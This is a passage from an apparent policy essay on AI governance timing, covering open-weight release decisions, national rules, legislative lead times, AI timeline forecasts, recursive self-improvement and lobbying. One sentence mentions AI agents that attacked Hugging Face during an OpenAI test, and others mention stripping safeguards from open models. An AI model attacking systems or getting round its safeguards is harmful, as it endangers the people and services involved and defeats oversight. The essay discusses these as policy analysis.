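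Monitoring matters more for the next release than for the one already made. Commey recommends reviewing the decision when a comparable foreign model appears, when running costs fall sharply, when someone removes the safeguards or when defenders fail to install the promised protection. A developer that delays a release by six months to give defenders time should record how many hospitals patched their software in that period, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the delay protected anyone.

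### What governments have decided

The American government supports American open-weight models and distrusts Chinese ones. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. In July 2024 the department recommended monitoring them without restricting them. The Trump administration promoted open-weight models in its action plan of July 2025.

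In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models during the 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House told companies that American open-weight models would be exempt, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua reported that the tests would be voluntary and cover closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Open models might face tests later if their abilities improved sharply.

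The exemption is hard to justify because a company can withdraw a closed model if a test reveals a problem after release, but it can't withdraw published weights. A test of an open model is therefore useful only before publication. The government can reply that American open models are less capable and that small companies can't withstand delays, but it could have exempted weaker models of both kinds instead.

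American policy towards Chinese models is less settled. In July, officials considered restricting American companies' use of them. By November they were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose such use, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for instance, uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer service. Two Republican committee chairs wanted to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Such rules might reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, but criminals would ignore them.

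The European Union regulates open models according to their capability. The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act puts more weight on safeguards before release because developers can't easily monitor an open model afterwards.

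Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, identifies a gap in these rules. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and the EU's guidelines judge this largely by the computing power used. Removing safeguards takes very little computing power, so the most dangerous changes can fall below the threshold, although other laws may still apply to what people do with the modified model.

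China encourages open models while regulating public AI services at home. Under its 2023 rules, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must meet requirements on content, data and labelling, and some must pass security assessments. The rules exempt research and internal use. A 2025 government plan promotes international open-source communities and help for poorer countries. Chinese officials can order a domestic service to stop, but they have no more power over copies of Kimi K3 in Brazil or Germany than Moonshot does.

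### What the developers want

In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote an open letter urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. More than two dozen companies signed it, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, but Anthropic did not. In The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026), Huang called open-weight models essential to the safe adoption of AI across the economy. They also bring Nvidia more customers for its chips, and Nvidia owns Hugging Face, the main platform for downloading them.

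Anthropic's chief executive replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had "never advocated for a ban" and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* notes that critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the danger because cheap open models compete with its own.

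OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed, but in August 2025 it released the weights of gpt-oss after testing what people could do with the model by maliciously retraining it. OpenAI signed Huang's letter, but The Decoder mentions claims that the company still lobbies against open weights.

Meta has changed course more visibly. It published the weights of its Llama models, and in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that openness was best for both the company and the world. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing the weights. Four months later it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called for fewer barriers to open models.

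Business reasons could explain each of these moves. A company that is behind can use a free model to win users and undercut a rival's prices, and one that catches up has more to gain from charging for access. Commey argues that commercial incentives can lead companies to restrict models too much or publish them too freely. A company that sells access earns revenue from the restriction while defenders elsewhere are harmed by it, and one that profits from wide adoption does so while other people suffer the misuse. A developer's preference is therefore poor evidence of what is best for everyone else.

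### The dispute over restriction

People who favour restriction mainly argue that publication can't be undone. Amodei, for example, fears that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas building defences would take years even in the best case. A six-month head start would achieve little against that danger. If the fear is justified, the model should stay unpublished until the defences exist, however many good uses it has.

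Opponents of restriction reply that it moves the danger elsewhere. If American companies stop publishing capable models, users can download Chinese ones, and American officials lose influence over the safeguards. Gomes adds that activity may move from services that somebody can monitor to private machines and unregulated providers. He cites evidence that people smuggled restricted chips and that employees use forbidden AI tools. This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restricting weights would fail to reduce serious harm, because a rule can be useful even if some people break it.

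Opponents of restricting release also argue that it would hurt countries that can't train their own models. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips needed for AI. For the rest, published models that run on ordinary servers may be the only ones they can adapt and control.

Only a small number of companies can afford to train an open model near the frontier, though millions of people can modify one. Both sides of the debate sometimes overlook this. A restriction could therefore work by binding those few developers rather than everyone who downloads a model. Most of the leading developers are Chinese, so an American rule alone would not cover the most important suppliers.

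Export controls can affect these suppliers only indirectly. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that the controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. A shortage of chips may slow the training of the next Chinese model, but it does not affect weights that are already public.

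A shared rule for the most dangerous capabilities would be more promising than a general restriction. Amodei and Z.AI disagree about a great deal, but both want developers to test capable models before release, and Z.AI has accepted in writing that it should withhold some of them. The United States and China could agree on tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons without agreeing on whether openness is good. They would still have to decide who runs the tests and what happens when a company publishes a model that has failed them.

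## Estimating when an answer is needed

If the United States and China began negotiating a shared test for dangerous models tomorrow, developers might publish those models before the two governments finished. Brundage warned that policies could be slow to implement and that advances could come as a surprise. Governments have since passed enough AI laws to show how long implementation takes. It is much harder to predict when advances will come, because forecasters' estimates differ by decades.

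### How long an answer takes

Lead time is the time from the start of work on a policy question until the answer is in force. It has five stages. Researchers work out what might help, somebody with authority proposes a rule, a legislature or a group of governments adopts it, the rule starts to apply, and an authority gains the power to punish violations.

The European Union's AI Act went through all five. The European Commission appointed an expert group in June 2018, published a white paper in February 2020 and proposed the Act in April 2021. Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in December 2023 and signed the law in June 2024. Bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026, 64 months after its proposal.

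Other parts will take longer. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and in July 2026 an amending law moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, 80 and 88 months after the proposal.

The 64 months leave out the research stage. Counting from the expert group, the lead time was 98 months. It was shorter for the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's proposal contained no specific rules for these models, but Parliament added duties for them in June 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn attention to them, and the Commission could enforce the final version 38 months later. A new question can therefore get an answer much sooner if the legislature is already considering a suitable bill.

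Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone. Formal talks on binding limits began only in December 1986, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer nine months later. By then scientists had found the hole over Antarctica, and the few companies that made the chemicals could expect to sell substitutes. The negotiators also accepted a weak first version, which froze consumption from July 1989 and required rich countries to halve it over about ten years. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out.

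American states can move faster. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, took effect twelve months after a senator introduced it.

| Stage | EU AI Act | Montreal Protocol | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research begins | June 2018 | June 1974 | September 2024 |
| Proposal | April 2021 | December 1986 | January 2025 |
| Adoption | June 2024 | September 1987 | September 2025 |
| First duties apply | February 2025 | July 1989 | January 2026 |
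| Enforcement | August 2026 (general-purpose models) | June 1990 (provisional procedure) | January 2026 |
| Proposal to enforcement | 64 months | 42 months | 12 months |

SB 53 passed quickly partly because it required less than an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The earlier bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to submit to outside audits. SB 53 requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Most of the large developers were already publishing safety plans.

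Voluntary promises take even less time. In July 2023 seven AI companies agreed to safety commitments at the White House, eleven weeks after Vice President Harris called in the heads of four leading firms. The White House accord of September 2026 came 17 days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Neither agreement has penalties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 needed only his signature and did bind federal agencies, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

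All the fast cases needed only a few people to agree, and most required those people to give up little that they wanted to keep. A rule on publishing safety plans might therefore take a year. An inspection treaty between rivals requires hostile governments to agree to significant concessions, so it may take even longer than the AI Act's 64 months.

### Working back from a forecast

The latest safe start date is the date the problem is expected to arrive minus the lead time. Work that begins in December 2026 and takes as long as the AI Act did from proposal to enforcement will finish in April 2032. If it also needs a research stage as long as the EU's, it will finish in February 2035.

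The most alarming prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without any AI.

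In July 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a language test, and learn an old video game. They expected the "first general AI system", which must also assemble a model car from instructions, in October 2032.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses the most demanding threshold. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asks when AI will outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts. Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, and the expert panel put the chance of that at 80%.

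| Forecast | Event | Expected | Start by, if it takes 64 months | Start by, if it takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 at the latest | August 2022 | December 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | April 2023 | August 2027 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | June 2027 | October 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than top professionals | 2047 | 2042 | 2046 |
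| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than top professionals | 2050 | 2045 | 2049 |

The dates in the table are forecasts of different events. A company could automate its own research in 2027 while robots still struggled with model cars in 2032. A planner should use the date of the event that would make the policy necessary. For an agreement to slow a race, that event is probably the automation of AI research, since the leader could then get far ahead. A new tax base is needed when AI does a large share of paid work, which could be many years later. The timing of rules on open weights depends on when an open model can give real help with a biological weapon, which none of these forecasts covers.

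Forecasts also change faster than laws do. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a lower bar, reached when a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, then gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later, the whole group thought 2027 likely.

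The group's record gives some reason for caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later revised this to about 75%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), criticises the measurements behind such forecasts, since benchmarks favour well-defined tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. He says that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work, and that the gap between OpenAI's results and the forecasts widened between June and October. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November update, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also warns against plans that depend on it arriving, or not arriving,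 that year.

### Replacing dates with odds

One way to meet Mowshowitz's demand is to plan for a range of dates. Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that lasting disagreement among experts should leave everyone else with a wide range of possible years. As an example, he uses a forecast Kokotajlo made before the November update. Kokotajlo gave AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks a 28% chance of arriving during the current presidential term, 35% during the next term, 13% during the one after and 24% after that.

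The chance that a policy is ready in time is the chance that the event comes after the policy takes effect.

| Policy in force by | Months from December 2026 | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 25 | 72% |
| January 2033 | 73 | 37% |
| January 2037 | 121 | 24% |

A policy with the AI Act's lead time would be ready in April 2032, late in the next presidential term. If the risk is spread evenly over that term, the policy has about a 44% chance of being in time. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, so a planner who looked only at the median would conclude that the work would finish two years late and abandon it despite that chance.

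Relying only on the median of Ord's own forecast leads to the opposite mistake. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. A smooth curve through these three figures gives roughly a one-in-four chance that transformative AI arrives before April 2032, even though a policy ready that month would be about six years ahead of the median.

In Kokotajlo's forecast, the risk is almost 9 percentage points a year during the next presidential term. Finishing a year earlier during that term therefore raises the chance of being ready by about 9 points, whether the year is saved by faster research, a shorter legislative debate or an earlier start.

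A government can also pursue a weak rule and a strong one together. Suppose a reporting law could be in force by January 2029 and would prevent a quarter of the expected harm if AI arrives after that date. A full inspection system would prevent all of it, but only if AI arrives after January 2033, when the system could be ready. With Kokotajlo's odds, the reporting law alone prevents 18% of the harm and the inspection system alone prevents 37%. Together they prevent about 46%, because the weak law helps if AI arrives between the two dates. The combination is worthwhile only if passing the weak law doesn't use up the political will for the strong one.

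Ord expects many government ministers to respond to uncertainty about the date by picking whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears of a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year and carries on as if it won't. Others will want to wait until the uncertainty is resolved, but he thinks that probably won't happen until the event is imminent, when only crude measures will be left.

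### What sudden advances add

The calculation so far assumes that AI progress continues at a fixed pace while a legislature passes a law. Suppose a forecaster expects a dangerous capability in December 2032, after six more years of progress at the usual rate. A policy ready in April 2032 would be eight months early. Faster AI research would not speed up the legislature, so if progress doubled in speed, the capability would arrive in December 2029 and the same policy would be 28 months late.

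There are signs that progress has already sped up. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to running its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure measures how much the models were used, and the share could have started from almost nothing. Still, a change that large inside one company took much less time than any of the laws above.

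#### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI that speeds up AI research could produce better AI, which would speed up research again. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would keep accelerating without any extra people or computing power. In their model, it does so if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- **The return to research.** Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets this at 1.
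- **What better algorithms add to capability.** The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. On that scale the number is about 6.5.
- **What capability adds to research.** This is the increase in research productivity from one more ECI point, and nobody has measured it well.

Since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached this threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive.

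Anthropic's staff reported that a model from April 2026 made them four times as productive, while early 2025 models had shown no clear benefit. Cunningham and colleagues spread that fourfold gain over 16 ECI points, which gives a rough estimate of 9% per point. Multiplying this by the paper's other two numbers gives about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration needs.

The true gain may be less than fourfold, because people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them and because research also needs computing power, which doesn't increase when staff work faster. If the gain was twofold, the figure falls from 9% to about 4% per point. But 9% is an average, and recent points may have added more. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each added 17%, which is over the threshold. The paper reports that the effect has been growing, so its result is weak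 evidence about 2027. It does give companies something specific to publish, namely how much more research they get done with each new model.

Even if the condition holds, other things could stop the acceleration. New algorithms may work only with more computing power, and useful data may run out. Local opposition may also matter, since Americans got at least 20 data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

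#### How fast the loop can turn

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) studies the most extreme case, in which capability rises towards infinity by a fixed date. Common economic models allow this, but Ord points out that each round of improvement takes some time, which he calls the generation time. However large the improvements are, capability can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

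For example, if the first doubling of capability takes 24 months, the next 12, the next 6 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 48 months. Ord thinks it very unlikely that doubling times could keep shrinking like this in practice, because training a model or making a chip takes some minimum time. He expects growth to speed up as machines take over the research, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and eventually level off.

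That doesn't solve the problem for legislators. Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. Capability then doubles five times in the first 46.5 months and, if it doesn't level off, another 17 times in the remaining 17.5 months of the AI Act's lead time. A law based on a study of the first three years would take effect when AI was far more capable.

Ord also shows that an observer can't tell from any record of growth over a limited period whether growth will go on to explode. Governments therefore can't count on a clear warning, but he suggests that they might get better information by requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times. If those times fell from six months to two, a regulator would know that it had to act sooner, even if benchmark scores looked ordinary.

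In 2025, experts in a METR pilot study cited by Cunningham and colleagues gave a median 20% chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters gave 8%. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. These forecasts predate METR's estimate that one company's progress had already doubled in speed, so they may now be too low.

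### Whether slow adoption leaves time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this debate should focus on how quickly people adopt AI rather than how quickly the technology advances. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from the much slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors. A technology affects society when people use it, so on this view governments will have decades to respond even if laboratories advance quickly. Rendall and colleagues mention a similar doubt, that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything.

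The evidence from businesses supports them so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of only 1.4% over the next three years.

Slow adoption leaves more time to answer some questions than others. Income can shift from workers to the owners of AI only as fast as firms adopt it, so slow adoption leaves time to design taxes and funds. It leaves much less time to deal with an arms race. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own tests, so no customer had to adopt them first. A laboratory can also automate its own research without waiting for other organisations to change. If a model's weights are open, a criminal group can use it within a week, though hospitals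 may take years to adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that attackers face practical obstacles too, and that defenders can use the same tools. Both points often hold for ordinary crime. But a government that relies on slow adoption should check whether the harm it fears requires many people to change their habits or only a few.

### What to do early and what can wait

These estimates matter largely because some of the work should wait. Ord explains why in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project. People understand distant problems poorly. A researcher who spends ten years on one may find that it was the wrong danger, that somebody else would have solved it anyway, or that later tools would have made the work easy. Ord guessed that specific research done decades ahead could have less than a tenth of the value of the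 same research done later.

He gave four reasons for starting other kinds of work early. A change of direction helps more the sooner it comes. Skills and influence last, so people who acquire them early can use them for longer. Work that attracts more workers can grow for years, and he thought one early hour of it might produce a hundred later hours. Some projects consist of steps that people must do in order, so adding staff at the end doesn't help much. He was least certain how many years early such projects need to start.

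When Ord was writing, surveyed experts expected human-level AI in about 2040 or 2050. That was 25 to 35 years away, so it made sense to build the field before doing much of the specific research. The case for delaying that research gets weaker as the problem gets closer and easier to see, and the slower kinds of field-building may no longer produce results in time. In 2026, Ord recalled that he hadn't known what "AI governance" meant when he first met Dafoe ten years earlier, and that hundreds of people now work on it. A new field that took as long to grow would be ready around 2036.

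Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives another reason to prioritise work on early dangers, even when they are unlikely. If AI comes soon, only people already working on the problem can help, so each of them makes a bigger difference than if AI comes later and many people have decades to prepare. He defined "soon" as within twenty years and "later" as the fifty years after that.

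His first model compares the direct value of work on AI coming soon and on AI coming later, using median estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. They thought AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later. They judged work on the soon case 1.5 times as relevant, because people could see the problem better. They also expected the later case to receive ten times as much work, which makes each extra hour on it a tenth as valuable. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and 10 gives 3.3, so work on the soon case is about three times as valuable. In his second model, which assumes that work on a problem attracts more work in proportion to what people have already done, work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable.

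The inputs have changed since 2015. If AI is now as likely to come soon as later, and nothing else is different, work on the soon case is 15 times as valuable as work on the later one under the first model, and three times as valuable under the second. But many more people now prepare for early AI. Ord thinks the professionals in this field already hedge strongly towards early dates and may even be betting on them. If the later case will get only half as much work as the soon one, the ratio under the first model falls from 15 to 0.75, which slightly favours the later case. The choice therefore depends heavily on which case other people are working on.

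*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) addresses a similar question about money and concludes that funders should probably spend more now. It names the FTX Foundation as a crucial funder. The cryptocurrency exchange behind that foundation went bankrupt in November 2022, which shows that money saved for later work may not be available when it is needed.

Applied to races, the sharing of benefits and openness, these arguments suggest roughly the following order.

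| Work | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and testing devices that monitor chips | Now | Each step depends on the one before, and governments must trust the result |
| Giving regulators the power to inspect laboratories and collect incident reports | Now | Laws take years, and the power is useful whatever future models look like |
| Training people who can inspect AI companies | Now | Their skills will still be useful if the danger changes |
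| Drafting a tax on AI income | Soon | A finished draft shortens the lead time in a crisis |
| Setting the rate of that tax | When data show who gains | Legislatures can change a rate quickly, and early guesses will probably be wrong |
| Choosing the capability at which a model needs a licence | Shortly before the law applies, then regularly | Tests go out of date within months |
| Judging whether to release a particular model | In the months before release | The answer depends on the model and on what others have published |

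Some items belong early for a different reason, which is that people will resist them more once they know what they stand to lose.

A legislature can pass a law and leave some questions to be answered later. The AI Act, for example, lets the Commission change the computing threshold for systemic risk without repeating the full legislative process. The slow work of creating an authority and giving it legal powers was complete before anyone knew what the right threshold would be in 2026. The drawbacks are that companies know less about the rules they will face, and that an authority with wide discretion gives lobbyists an obvious target.

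## Spotting which views and interests harden early

Brundage mentioned fixed views and fixed interests together when he argued for settling some AI questions early, but the two can harden at different speeds. In 2025 and 2026, views on AI changed considerably, while groups with interests in AI became richer and better organised.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the idea to AI and quotes his summary that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

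Collingridge proposed ways to deal with the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many people cite the dilemma and few read his proposals. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies that tolerate mistakes, and to make decisions in small steps. He also defined "control cost" as the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong.

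Suppose governments want a monitoring device on every advanced AI chip, at a hypothetical price of $1,000 each. With a million chips in use, the control cost is $1 billion. If governments wait until ten million are in use, the cost rises to $10 billion.

Knowledge and control also have separate parts. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, lists what a government needs to control a risk: technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A government can acquire most of these before it knows exactly which harm it will face.

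### Money and organised interests

Investment makes a choice harder to change when owners can't easily use what they have built for anything else. When this has happened, a given rule would cost them much more now than before they built. A frontier data centre has all four of Collingridge's marks of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure.

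He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. To be safe, planners forecast high growth in demand and built power stations to meet it. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, which seemed to confirm the forecast. AI companies could repeat this by building capacity for the demand they expect and then cutting prices so that it gets used.

A planned data centre is still easy to stop before it is built, and local opposition ended several such projects in early 2026. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) reports that 61% of voters opposed building more data centres. The University of Georgia polled 1,000 likely voters by telephone from 7 to 15 October, with a margin of error of 3.1 points.

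Owners can also defend an investment through politics. An interest is organised when it has its own staff and money and carries on after losing a vote. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). It began with more than $100 million in pledges and opposes strict AI rules. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

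These figures date from before the November elections and represent pledges, plans and a gift, not total spending. Together, the first two are about eight times Anthropic's gift. Neither Leading the Future nor Public First Action existed at the start of 2025. The companies' disagreement leaves more room for a decision than a united industry would.

### Party identity

If party identity is shaping views on AI, the gap between the parties widens in the same direction each time a pollster repeats a question. The longest useful series of polls comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited.

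| More concerned than excited | November 2021 | Summer 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 50% |
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% |
| Republicans | Mid-40s | 59% | 50% |

The total was 52% again in June 2026, when Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Opinion within each party kept shifting after 2023, although the total alone would suggest that it had settled by then. Pew Research Center found that the share fell by 9 points among Republicans between 2023 and 2025, while it rose among Democrats. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) notes that Republicans had been about 15 points more worried than Democrats in the earlier surveys, but that gap had almost disappeared.

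It may since have reversed. An AP-NORC poll from October 2026, reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans. The question differs from Pew's, so the result doesn't extend Pew's series.

Republicans may be following their president, who promotes AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported a survey in which 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, against 35% of Democratic-aligned Americans. In January, Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) found that 63% of 1,005 registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, while 57% of Trump's "MAGA" supporters had confidence in it. If the next president is a Democrat, that confidence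 could shift from Republicans to Democrats.

Specific policies divide the parties less than general attitudes do. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, nationally, 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted a new federal agency to oversee AI. In 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, large majorities of both parties also favoured international treaties to regulate large-scale AI programs.

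Two months earlier, however, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) had found a partisan split among 1,002 registered voters. Six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. The wording probably explains much of the difference between the two surveys. Fox News made people choose between cooperation and independence, while the treaty question offered a particular policy. The Program for Public Consultation also picked its topics because earlier surveys had found agreement on them, so its results can't show how common agreement is.

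A politician who wants a treaty should therefore worry less about today's support for it than about working with other countries on AI becoming only one party's position. That hasn't clearly happened yet. The AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI.

### Legal precedent and the fight over state laws

A legal choice has hardened when lawmakers copy it into new laws after the original is gone. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) said there was "no solid evidence" behind the computing thresholds in that order and in the EU's AI Act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both laws on frontier AI, use the same number.

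Congress can override such state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, but a Republican congressman proposed a temporary ban in September, and party leaders then tried and failed to attach one to the annual defence bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month.

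Voters seemed to side with the states. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* describes a December 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against a federal ban. In the poll, 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to block the Republican effort. Campaigners' polls tend to favour the campaign, so the more informative result is that 74% of Republicans thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

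Neither side has settled the question. Each new state law makes a federal ban on such laws harder to impose, because companies have set up ways to comply, officials have jobs enforcing it and voters have something to lose. But companies that have to follow many different state laws may also start asking Congress for a single national one.

### Public promises

A promise has hardened if the person who made it keeps it even after it goes against their interests. By that measure, AI companies' promises have not hardened. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Meta stopped publishing the weights of its flagship models, and OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' returns once the cap began to matter.

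OpenAI's change took longest, and outside enforcement slowed it more than the company's own earlier statements did. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal power over its nonprofit and obtained concessions before they let the plan go ahead.

Politicians have changed their positions too. California's governor signed SB 53 a year after vetoing its stricter predecessor. The EU postponed duties that it had already written into law.

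### The split between AI safety and AI ethics

Views can also harden among the experts whom governments consult. AI safety researchers mostly study how capable systems might fail or escape control, while AI ethics researchers mostly study unfairness and other harms from systems in use. The two groups have competed for attention and money, and sometimes accuse each other of distracting the public.

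In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) measured how much the fields of AI ethics and AI safety engage with each other. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from the two main conferences and 1,780 safety papers, mostly from laboratories and individual researchers, up to July 2025. An AI model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it discussed the other field's positions and how much it combined the two fields' concerns.

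About 95% of the papers scored low on both. Of the remaining 163, 72 mixed the concerns without discussing the disagreement, 59 tried to connect the two fields, and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely to attack the other side, but only 1.5% of them did.

The study is better evidence of indifference than of hostility, since a paper on how a robot handles noisy data has little reason to mention racial bias. The scores are also rough. The researchers' scores at first matched the AI model's only moderately, and the match improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores. A single total for all years also can't show whether the split is widening. Evidence of that would be citations between the fields falling year after year.

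AI ethics and AI safety research overlap on some matters. Nearly a third of the papers that connect the two fields deal with moral reasoning, for example whose values an AI system should follow. Both fields also study open-weight models and weak governance, but ethics researchers usually ask who is accountable, while safety researchers ask about misuse. A proposal for publishing incident reports could address both concerns, but a government that consulted only one field would probably design it around that field's concern.

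### Whether lock-in is weaker than expected

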